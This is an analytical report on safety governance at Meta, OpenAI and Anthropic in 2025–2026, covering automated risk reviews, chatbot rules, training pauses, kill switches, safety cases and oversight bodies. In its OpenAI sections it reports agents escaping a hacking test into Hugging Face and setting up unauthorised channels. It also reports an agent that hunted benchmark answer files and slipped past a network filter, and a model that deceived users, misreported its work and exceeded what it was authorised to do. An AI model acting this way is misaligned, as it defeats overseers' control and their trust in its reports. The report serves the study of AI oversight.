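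OpenAI's ability to detect users' ages remains doubtful. Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children's use of technology, sent 982 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults. The testers mentioned middle school and puberty, and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their ages in its replies but never moved the accounts to the teenage version, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*. OpenAI's system also considers how old an account is and how it is used, so a week of artificial conversations may understate how well it identifies real teenagers, though it failed to switch the accounts even when testers stated their age.

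## Meta's automated risk reviews and its rules for chatbots

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, used to have employees check product changes for privacy and safety risks before launch. In 2025 it began using software for most of these checks and letting product teams choose when to involve a person. That year Reuters found that Meta's written rules allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta's lawyers, policy staff and chief ethicist had approved these rules, whereas OpenAI's outside advisers had objected to erotic chats.

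### From human reviewers to a questionnaire

Meta's reviewers asked whether a new feature could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. According to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025), a team could not release a change to billions of users until the reviewers approved it, so the reviewers had the power of concurrence. Current and former employees said that Meta had to conduct privacy reviews under its 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, over the company's handling of personal information.

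The work was also slow. Michel Protti, the Meta executive in charge of the reviews, wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) that experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in standard forms before a review could start. He said there were tens of thousands of reviews a year.

Under the system Meta introduced in spring 2025, a product team usually fills in a questionnaire about its project and gets an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision lists the risks and the requirements the team must meet, and the team itself confirms before launch that it has met them. People still review some projects, including those that involve new risks, but product teams decide which ones, according to an internal slide obtained by NPR.

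NPR's documents put the share of risk assessments that Meta would automate at up to 90 per cent. That was a plan rather than a measurement. Protti used the same figure in an internal post in March 2025, but his public account a year later gives no percentage, so the share Meta has actually automated is unknown. (A similar number from June 2026 concerns different work. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, was writing about the people who check users' posts.)

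Even the exact percentage of reviews that Meta automates would not show whether the system is safe, because most changes to an app are probably minor. If Meta conducted 30,000 reviews a year and automated 90 per cent, people would still handle 3,000, which could be enough if those included the dangerous projects.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people still handled novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. A small change in one of these areas can be harmless, but someone has to judge whether it is.

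Rob Sherman, who leads Meta's work on privacy compliance and AI policy, went further than the company's statement. According to CPO Magazine, he wrote in June 2025 that an internal tool flagged legal and policy requirements and played no part in decisions about risk. If he meant the same system, his description is consistent with the "instant decision" only if people write the rules in advance and the software matches each project to them. Matching a project to a rule still involves a judgement about risk, because the project may differ from the ordinary cases people wrote the rule for.

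In October 2025 Meta dismissed more than 100 employees from its risk team, most of whom had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Protti told staff that automation had made the results more accurate and reliable. By then Meta was using AI to review low-risk updates, followed by a human audit, and had people review products with high or novel risks.

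Protti's March 2026 article is the fullest recent description of the system. AI does the first pass in most cases, and Meta wants manual work to be "the fallback — not the default". The software scans proposals and code while engineers are still working on them, so it can find some problems earlier than a reviewer who sees the finished feature. Protti writes that experts double-check the AI for accuracy, but he doesn't say whether they check every result before launch or only a sample afterwards. Reviewers who check only after launch no longer have the power of concurrence. He also gives no error rates to support his claim that the results are better.

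### One change under both systems

Suppose an Instagram team wants to suggest new accounts to people who follow the same local sports club. Under the old system, the team describes the feature to a reviewer, who asks whose accounts Instagram will suggest. Some belong to teenagers who play for the club, and the reviewer realises an adult stranger could use the suggestions to find children who train nearby. The reviewer withholds approval until the team excludes everyone under 18, which delays the launch.

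Under the 2025 system, the team fills in the questionnaire. One question might be whether the project is aimed at minors, and the team honestly answers no, because it designed the feature for everyone. Another might be whether the project collects new data, which it does not. The software classes the feature as low risk and requires an off switch and an updated help page. The team does both, confirms this, and launches. An auditor may pick out the project later, but strangers could have been using the feature for weeks by then.

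Nobody on the team lied or broke a rule. They could have asked for a human review, but only if they had suspected a danger they were not trained to see, and asking would have slowed them down. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Under the old system, the launch itself triggered a human review, whereas now a review depends on how the team describes its project or whether it asks for help.

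The 2026 version might catch this mistake, because software that reads the code could detect that the feature uses teenagers' accounts, which a tired human reviewer might miss. Meta could compare their reliability by having people review a random sample of low-risk projects before launch and counting how often they disagree with the software.

As another safeguard, Meta could make some subjects trigger a review automatically, as NASA's 2025 directive did. For example, it could send every feature that uses children's accounts to a human reviewer, whatever the product team writes on the form.

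### The chatbot standards

In August 2025 Reuters described *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. It defined which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters report, the standards let a chatbot "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". One example the standards listed as acceptable was a compliment on a shirtless eight-year-old's body.

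The standards did forbid describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. The writers had evidently considered what to let a chatbot say to a child, so the standards are less likely to reflect a simple drafting error. According to the document, legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were wrong and contradicted company policies, which prohibited sexual role play between adults and minors. He also admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters questioned, and it declined to share the updated document, so outsiders could not check the correction.

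Stone's explanation does not account for how so many reviewers approved an error. They may have signed without reading every example, or read the passages and thought them tolerable, since acceptable answers were, according to the document, not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School distinguished between letting a user post troubling material and producing it. Staff used to judging users' posts could have overlooked that difference.

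A list of departments that approved 200 pages doesn't show which of these happened. If a child-safety specialist had been required to separately sign the pages about children, it would at least be clear that someone qualified had read them.

### What the court papers show

Some of Meta's safety staff had objected to romantic chatbots well before Reuters obtained the standards. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes their messages, which became public in January 2026 through a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that offering adults romantic AI characters who were under 18 was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block such characters.

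They seem to have won that argument. In February an employee reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also opposed romance between adults and under-age characters and wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers. But according to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed". In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, and that the AI group's managers had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. Staff were also working on romance chatbots for users under 18. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, thought Meta's approach was unwise.

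The evidence about Zuckerberg is second-hand, since he wrote none of the documents cited in the filing, and the state chose which ones to cite. Stone accused the state of cherry-picking and pointed to Zuckerberg's reported instructions on younger users and under-age characters. Those instructions weaken the state's claim that he rejected reasonable limits, but they do not explain the refusal of parental controls. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* found sexualised under-age characters among Meta's chatbots, so Meta had apparently failed to enforce even the limit that Zuckerberg and the safety staff agreed on.

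If the messages are accurate, refusing the parental controls was an override. Employees learned of it from colleagues, who said it was Zuckerberg's decision. A risk acceptance that he had signed and explained would have been much better. It is also unclear whether the people who approved the chatbot standards knew about the objections. Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions in January 2026 while it worked on a new version.

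New Mexico's case was much broader than chatbots, covering sexual material and sexual approaches to children on Facebook and Instagram. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that jurors examined internal correspondence and heard from executives, engineers and former employees. Meta incurred a judgment of nearly $1 billion in New Mexico in August 2026, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group. The judgment does not establish what Zuckerberg decided about the chatbots.

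### A missing reviewer and one who approves

In the sports-club example, no reviewer saw the danger because the project was never sent to one. Meta could fix that by changing the criteria for human review so that people see more projects. That would not have helped with the chatbot standards, which reviewers from several departments had already approved. Those reviewers needed more knowledge of children's safety, more time to read, or more freedom to refuse. Adding another approver might only have made it even less clear who was responsible.

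Approving a rulebook can also do harm that skipping review does not, because it lets a team go ahead with confidence when it might otherwise have worried that it had overlooked something. An employee who objects later also has to explain why the chief ethicist was wrong.

Automated reviews can spread the effects of a bad approval. EPIC argues in *Does Meta Care About User Safety* that AI cannot accurately assess social risks or make up for Meta's flawed policies. Its claim about the policies is stronger. Software that checked chatbots against the 2025 standards would have allowed romantic conversations with children every time. But people had approved those standards, so bringing back human reviewers would not be enough on its own.

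### Lawyers and research on children in virtual reality

Reviewers also depend on what researchers are allowed to write down. In September 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that current and former Meta employees, represented by the legal group Whistleblower Aid, had given Congress documents about research on children who used the company's virtual reality headsets. The employees alleged that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked this research after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies in 2021.

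Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, described an interview with a family in Germany. The mother said she did not let her sons interact with strangers in virtual reality, but her teenage son said that adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. According to Sattizahn, his manager had the recording and written notes of the teenager's account deleted.

Meta denied suppressing research and said the employees had selected examples to fit a false story. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since 2022. It also said that privacy rules require companies to delete information collected without a parent's consent from children under 13.

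The number of studies shows that Meta allowed research on these subjects, but the employees complained about what lawyers did to the research. The privacy rules are a better defence, since a company should not keep a child's identifiable data without permission. But Meta could have deleted the recording and kept an anonymous note that a family had reported sexual approaches to a child under ten. Without that note, a safety reviewer might honestly conclude that the research had found no such problem.

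The employees also produced legal guidance that suggested involving lawyers in sensitive studies so that attorney-client privilege would protect the communications. This privilege lets a client keep confidential exchanges with a lawyer out of court if their purpose is to get legal advice. It is valuable because people speak more frankly when an opponent can't use their words at trial. A researcher who thinks a headset breaks children's privacy law should be able to ask a lawyer plainly, and the lawyer should be able to confirm it and tell the researcher to stop.

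The privilege covers the conversation with the lawyer, not the underlying facts. But if lawyers commission a study and receive its results, the company may claim that the report itself is legal advice. It will then hesitate to circulate the report, because sharing it widely can forfeit the privilege, and the safety staff who most need the findings may never see them.

American courts can lift attorney-client privilege when a client uses a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. A judge in Washington, DC, did so in October 2025 in a lawsuit over harm to teenagers on Meta's platforms, Bloomberg Law reported. She cited evidence that lawyers had advised researchers to block or alter findings that could increase Meta's liability. Meta said these were routine legal discussions and that nobody had deleted any findings.

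Companies could avoid much of this dispute by keeping two documents. The researcher would put the methods and findings in the ordinary file, where safety reviewers could read them, and the lawyer would advise on the legal consequences in a separate, privileged memo. Lawyers could still suggest corrections to the report, but the researcher would have the right to keep the original version and record any disagreement.

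However, opponents can use a company's candid research against it in court. EPIC notes that the states suing Meta over harm to children relied heavily on Meta's internal studies and messages. Executives who have seen this may decide it is safer not to commission such research.

### The auditor

Meta settled that case in August 2026, agreeing to pay up to about $17 billion and to change how its apps treat teenagers. It denied the allegations. The agreement, which a federal judge signed on 26 August, gave Meta six months to change its products, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

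The settlement also requires an independent auditor, whom Meta and a committee of up to six state attorneys general must choose together. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the auditor will have access to staff, systems, raw data and internal messages, and can take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations do not bind the company.

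The auditor will be harder to mislead than a reviewer who sees only a questionnaire, but its job is to check whether Meta keeps the terms of the settlement, so most new features will still go through Meta's own system. The settlement also forbids Meta to make misleading statements about its safety features, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). This gives Meta's lawyers a reason to read the safety research before they approve a public claim. Parents will probably not be able to compare the claims with the research, because the states appear to have to keep the auditor's reports confidential.

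## OpenAI's training pauses and withheld model in 2026

OpenAI twice paused work on its most capable models in 2026 and shelved another model shortly before its planned release. Delays like these are expensive for a company racing its competitors, so they are good evidence that its managers will sometimes stop for safety reasons, but much weaker evidence that anyone else could make them stop. Under OpenAI's rules, safety staff advise management, which makes the decisions. A committee of directors can delay a release, but the published accounts of the 2026 decisions do not credit it with stopping anything.

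### Who advises and who decides

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's main policy on catastrophic risk. OpenAI (2023) introduced it in December 2023, together with a Preparedness team to assess such risks and a Safety Advisory Group to advise on them. In May 2026 the company added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

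The process starts with tests of what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon or attacking well-defended computers. Staff compare the results with two thresholds, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and it needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model could open up new routes, so it needs safeguards during development. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when staff could not rule it out.

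The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company, then recommends safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, management "can approve or reject these recommendations", and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The group can therefore only advise, and its members work for the managers they advise.

The 2026 framework adds a useful requirement that OpenAI record why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. However, the advisory group and outside experts contribute to this record only "as available and appropriate", and the framework does not name the manager who accepts the risk. NASA's 2025 directive listed the name and role of the manager accepting the risk among the details that should go on file.

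The Safety and Security Committee is in a stronger position because it belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent. When OpenAI made it an independent board committee, the company gave it the power to delay a release until the model met safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. The article does not mention a similar power over training, which is what OpenAI paused both times in 2026.

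At least one committee member, Paul Christiano, has shown that he is willing to criticise the company. Christiano, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also attends the commercial company's board meetings as a non-voting observer (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*), which could help him hear about a plan before managers have committed to it.

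### The Preparedness team

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from one of its tests of hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's research systems and set up unauthorised ways to communicate, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. OpenAI's Preparedness team was responsible for anticipating such dangers.

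The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of that month. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays that report and OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story. Both sides agree that senior staff now cover separate subjects, so the dispute is largely about whether they still form a team.

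Their independence depends more on Jain's position than on the team's name. TNW reports that OpenAI moved safety work back into its research organisation in July and that the previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left at the same time. If Jain reports to an executive responsible for building the models, that executive can influence the career of the person judging them. The accounts do not say whom she reports to, who ordered the reorganisation, or whether anyone studied its likely effect on safety. OpenAI described the reorganisation as streamlining, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public and Altman was telling staff to drop side projects.

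There is a good argument for spreading safety specialists across the company. A cybersecurity expert who works beside the engineers learns early how a model behaves and can suggest a fix while it is still easy to make. Specialists in a separate office risk the isolation that David Woods warned about.

But someone also has to consider the dangers together. Suppose the cybersecurity specialist finds that a model can sometimes break out of its test environment, while another team finds that its written reasoning has become harder to monitor. Each team might accept its own finding as manageable, although the two problems together make the model much more dangerous than either would alone. A separate unit is more likely to notice the combined danger, and directors know whom to question if it doesn't.

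Combining the two would be better. Specialists could work inside the technical teams, while a small central unit with its own budget could write the overall assessment and send it to both the directors and management. Jain's group might already do something similar, but its position in the company is too unclear to tell.

Frequent reorganisation is a problem under either arrangement, because reviewers need time to learn where the weak points are and to earn enough respect that engineers listen to them. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, in May 2024, according to the newsletter Obsolete. In early 2026 it broke up its mission alignment team and moved the seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Dylan Scandinaro led Preparedness for only about five months before he moved to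 work on the risks of self-improving AI.

### The August pause

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it was developing. A model at that level could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general goal. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required.

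Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a wider pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model practises tasks and receives scores, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while staff did smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards.

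OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Fortune adds that the framework had committed the company to pausing at the Critical threshold. The framework itself requires only that safeguards be adequate during development, which means a pause is required only if they are not. OpenAI admitted that its safeguards were incomplete. Its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools, and many Astra projects did not yet meet the new security standard.

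OpenAI deserves credit for acting on preliminary tests. If it had kept training until the evidence was conclusive, the model might have become more dangerous. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the company was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

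OpenAI's announcement attributes the decision only to "we", and TNW noted that the company had not said who ordered the August slowdown. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended it, or managers may have acted first. The evidence came from OpenAI's own tests, which its staff had to interpret.

Employees may also have had influence outside the formal process. OpenAI called its approach "pacing", a word that Fortune connected to a public letter by safety experts. By October, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Such a petition is harder for managers to ignore than an advisory group's memo, because it comes from hundreds of people they need to keep.

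In August OpenAI also described a new rule for stopping a suspicious run. If the monitoring system detects what looks like a serious security breach, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are "expected to pause the activity". The rule is sensible because it calls for a pause when the teams are unsure. However, the research team may have a strong interest in finishing the run, and the word "expected" leaves some room for argument.

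OpenAI was meanwhile rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were reaching the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company said the rewrite would add safeguards, and parts of the framework dated from 2023. But a company that revises a rule just as it starts to cost money could also weaken it, which is a reason to require the board committee's approval for the changes rather than only inform the committee of them.

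### The September pause

The new rule soon failed. On 20 September an AI agent in training had to find information about a person from biographical details and clues in a blog post. It was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool gave useless results, it wrote code to try other search engines, but those requests failed. It then guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, a public test of search ability, and looked for the answer in the test's files. It also found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

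OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, and a person acknowledged it. The run did not stop automatically, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The August rule was meant to prevent this kind of hesitation.

After ending the run, OpenAI also stopped all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any other work in which those models used tools, until it had closed the gap and tested the system again. It decided not to resume training the model involved, although the scoring had correctly penalised the behaviour. The stoppage lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

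The evidence was stronger than in August, because the agent had got through a barrier. The accounts of the incident do not name the person who ordered the wider pause or show whether the Safety Advisory Group or the directors took part. The reviewer who acknowledged the alert is also unidentified, so outsiders cannot tell whether that person belonged to the team training the model or had the authority to end the run.

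In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction from a researcher or a monitoring system. Every job must check with Control Room before a model produces more output, and all jobs stop if Control Room fails. This solves the mechanical part of the September problem, but as CIOL points out, someone or something must still decide to intervene. OpenAI has not published how often staff use the system. A junior researcher may now be able to stop a dangerous job but still have no way to challenge an executive's decision to restart it.

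### GPT-6.1 Astra

During the September pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to add this later version of Astra to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October.

The model was better in some respects, such as giving up less often on hard tasks. But it was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done, and tried to use outside tools when that was unsafe, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. It also went beyond what users had authorised without asking them. If asked to tidy a folder, such a model might delete files and then describe the job incorrectly.

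Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). She told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The report did not identify the evaluations (The Free Press Journal, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Without the scores and the required standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the model failed a fixed test or managers made a broader judgement.

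Jain gave the public explanation, but it is unclear from the reports whether she made the decision. Researchers had flagged the behaviour during testing, so someone with the power to act clearly heard their safety concerns. But the researchers and tests were OpenAI's own, and a manager who wanted to launch might have interpreted "didn't quite" as close enough.

After withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI promised to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. It blocked the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra on those grounds one day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been most useful for publicity.

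### From research to release

OpenAI set out its current reviews in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it is released to the public.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers who train and test it, with no live internet access during frontier training | Isolation from other systems, and monitoring |
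| Internal deployment | Employees doing practical work, who may connect it to the internet, company messages and code | The model's own good behaviour, limits on its access, and monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside the company | The model's own good behaviour, and limits built into the product |

The review before staff use is the most important addition. The May framework mainly covered models OpenAI had released, and applied to internal use only for certain risks. But a model that employees connect to the company's code and messages can do serious damage even if no customer uses it.

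The weak point is that a safety review is compulsory, but sending it to the Safety Advisory Group appears to be optional. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the directors' committee. If the team that wants to advance a model also decides whether its case is serious enough for the group, it could avoid the group's review. OpenAI could remove the doubt by listing the cases that always go to the group and those that always go to the directors.

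### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use them. The people proposing an activity have to show why it is safe, whereas some Starliner staff found that people with concerns had to show why it was unsafe.

For a training run, the main claim might be that the model cannot harm anyone outside the company. That claim could rest on the smaller claims that the model cannot reach the internet and that monitors will catch it if it does. Engineers would support the first with the results of attempted break-outs and the second with the share of simulated attacks the monitors detected. A reviewer can challenge each claim separately, for instance by asking whether the testers tried every route out of the network.

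OpenAI already had a safety case of this kind for the September run. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The agent did reach the internet, and OpenAI cited that failed assumption when it explained why it had stopped. If the assumption had not been written down, staff could have argued that a short conversation with a chatbot was harmless. Monitoring did detect the access, but that did little good while nobody ended the run. A better safety case would also have stated who would stop the model and how quickly, with the results of a drill as evidence.

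OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said full safety cases were still an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes models behave in ways that are hard to predict. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, having recent versions of the model attack the test environment, and setting up alerts that automatically pause a run. They do not cover how staff or the public use models.

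OpenAI soon tightened the requirement. By November, every research job in which models act as agents had to be linked to an approved safety case, according to Raj (2026) in *Stopped in 35 secs*. The published descriptions do not specify who approves the safety cases. If the team that wants the run writes the case and its own manager approves it, the case could be well argued and still miss the flaw that an outsider would look for first. Safety cases would be more reliable if someone who gained nothing from the run had to try to refute them before it started.

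### Dismissed staff and outside assessors

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its work on safety cases, and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The three then wrote to the Safety Advisory Group and the directors' committee. Their paper *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* says that they acted within the company's norms and warns that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

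OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said the breach went beyond what the letter described but did not publish the evidence. Either side could be right, but even if OpenAI is, employees who don't know what the rules prohibit may say less to outside experts. OpenAI could reduce that harm by publishing the rules without discussing the three cases.

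OpenAI was also preparing to give outside assessors access. On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It linked the agreements to its commitments under a White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The assessors' access is valuable but falls short of what Altman promised. They can examine unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, and only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, quoted in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not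 pre-approved. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Apollo's terms on publication are better. Its six-person team will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can disclose a refusal to confirm. This gives readers some protection against a selective report.

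thezvi observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The assessors can discover that a model is deceptive or that a monitor misses attacks, but they have no power to delay the model.

### Could anyone make management stop?

OpenAI's managers appear to have agreed with each decision to stop in 2026. That is an achievement, since a company without any safety process might have continued. But a veto matters only when managers want to continue, and no such case is public. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended stopping every time, or managers may have rejected other recommendations that were not made public.

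The pressure to continue will probably grow. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI said its pause in training and evaluation hurt it competitively, and it argued for shared limits on AI development because a company that holds back alone can fall behind. Shared limits would make it easier for managers to stop, but they would not help much if the same managers decided whether a model had reached the limit.

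California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control and that the company puts growth before safety. The case could reveal internal records of what safety staff recommended. A further assessment that Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out in early 2027 may provide information sooner. OpenAI plans to include in it how test results affect its decisions to release models.

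## Anthropic's safety officer, outside reviewers and model welfare staff

At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, must both approve certain decisions about developing and releasing models. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, can only make recommendations. Anthropic also lets outsiders examine its reasoning about catastrophic risk, and it employs people who study whether its models could be harmed. The officer's powers come from a public policy that the board of directors approves, but that policy gives the welfare staff no role.

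### What the officer can block

Anthropic created the officer's post in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company also promised to pause if a model was about to reach a new level of danger before adequate safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense for a company to bind itself "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

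The change made the officer's job harder. Under the old policy, an officer who wanted to stop a model could point to a threshold and a missing safeguard. Now the officer usually has to persuade the chief executive that the risks outweigh the benefits, a claim that is easier to dispute.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report on the dangers of its models every three to six months. Staff specialists draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses, and the draft goes with their comments to the chief executive and the safety officer. These two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that follow from it. The officer's listed duties also include approving relevant development and deployment decisions.

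On a plain reading, this is the power of concurrence, but the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. It also doesn't state whom the officer reports to, or who can appoint or remove the officer. If the chief executive can replace an officer who refuses to concur, the officer does not have a veto.

The officer can only advise on other matters. The officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, but the policy does not state a right to cancel them. The officer and the chief executive together propose changes to the policy, which the board accepts or rejects. The officer also oversees whether safety work has enough resources, but the policy does not provide the officer with a separate budget.

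The officer does have the power to make judgement calls about what the policy means and when it applies. At OpenAI, Mira Murati had to find out for herself whether a lawyer had really exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review. An Anthropic employee with a similar doubt would at least know whom to ask. But the officer is also responsible for carrying out the policy, and so has a reason to interpret it in a way that is easy to satisfy.

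Anthropic's safety officers have not been independent by the standards of internal audit. In October 2024 the post passed from one co-founder, Sam McCandlish, to another, Jared Kaplan, who was also chief science officer. A co-founder understands the models and is hard to intimidate, but also has a large personal interest in the company's success. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi lists the chief science officer among the people who could veto a big advance in capabilities, but doubts that the policy will bind the company much, because Anthropic can rewrite it at any time.

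Timing is another weakness. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report for each new model, but it must publish a separate analysis when it releases one that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks, so staff could be using the model for weeks before outsiders learn of those risks. The August 2026 Risk Report has a section on a review before internal deployment, so the published analysis isn't the only check. The next Risk Report must also reconsider any such decision made since the last one.

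### The board, the trust and the staff

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear about a Risk Report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. Anthropic set up the trust so that people who own no shares in the company, and so have no stake in its profits, would choose some of its directors and eventually most of them.

The managers can approve a Risk Report by themselves unless their decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger other developers already create. In that case, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This extra check is sensible because a company in a race could defend almost any launch by pointing to its competitors. However, the managers also control how the report is written, so they could avoid the check by giving that argument less weight in the report than it had in their discussions.

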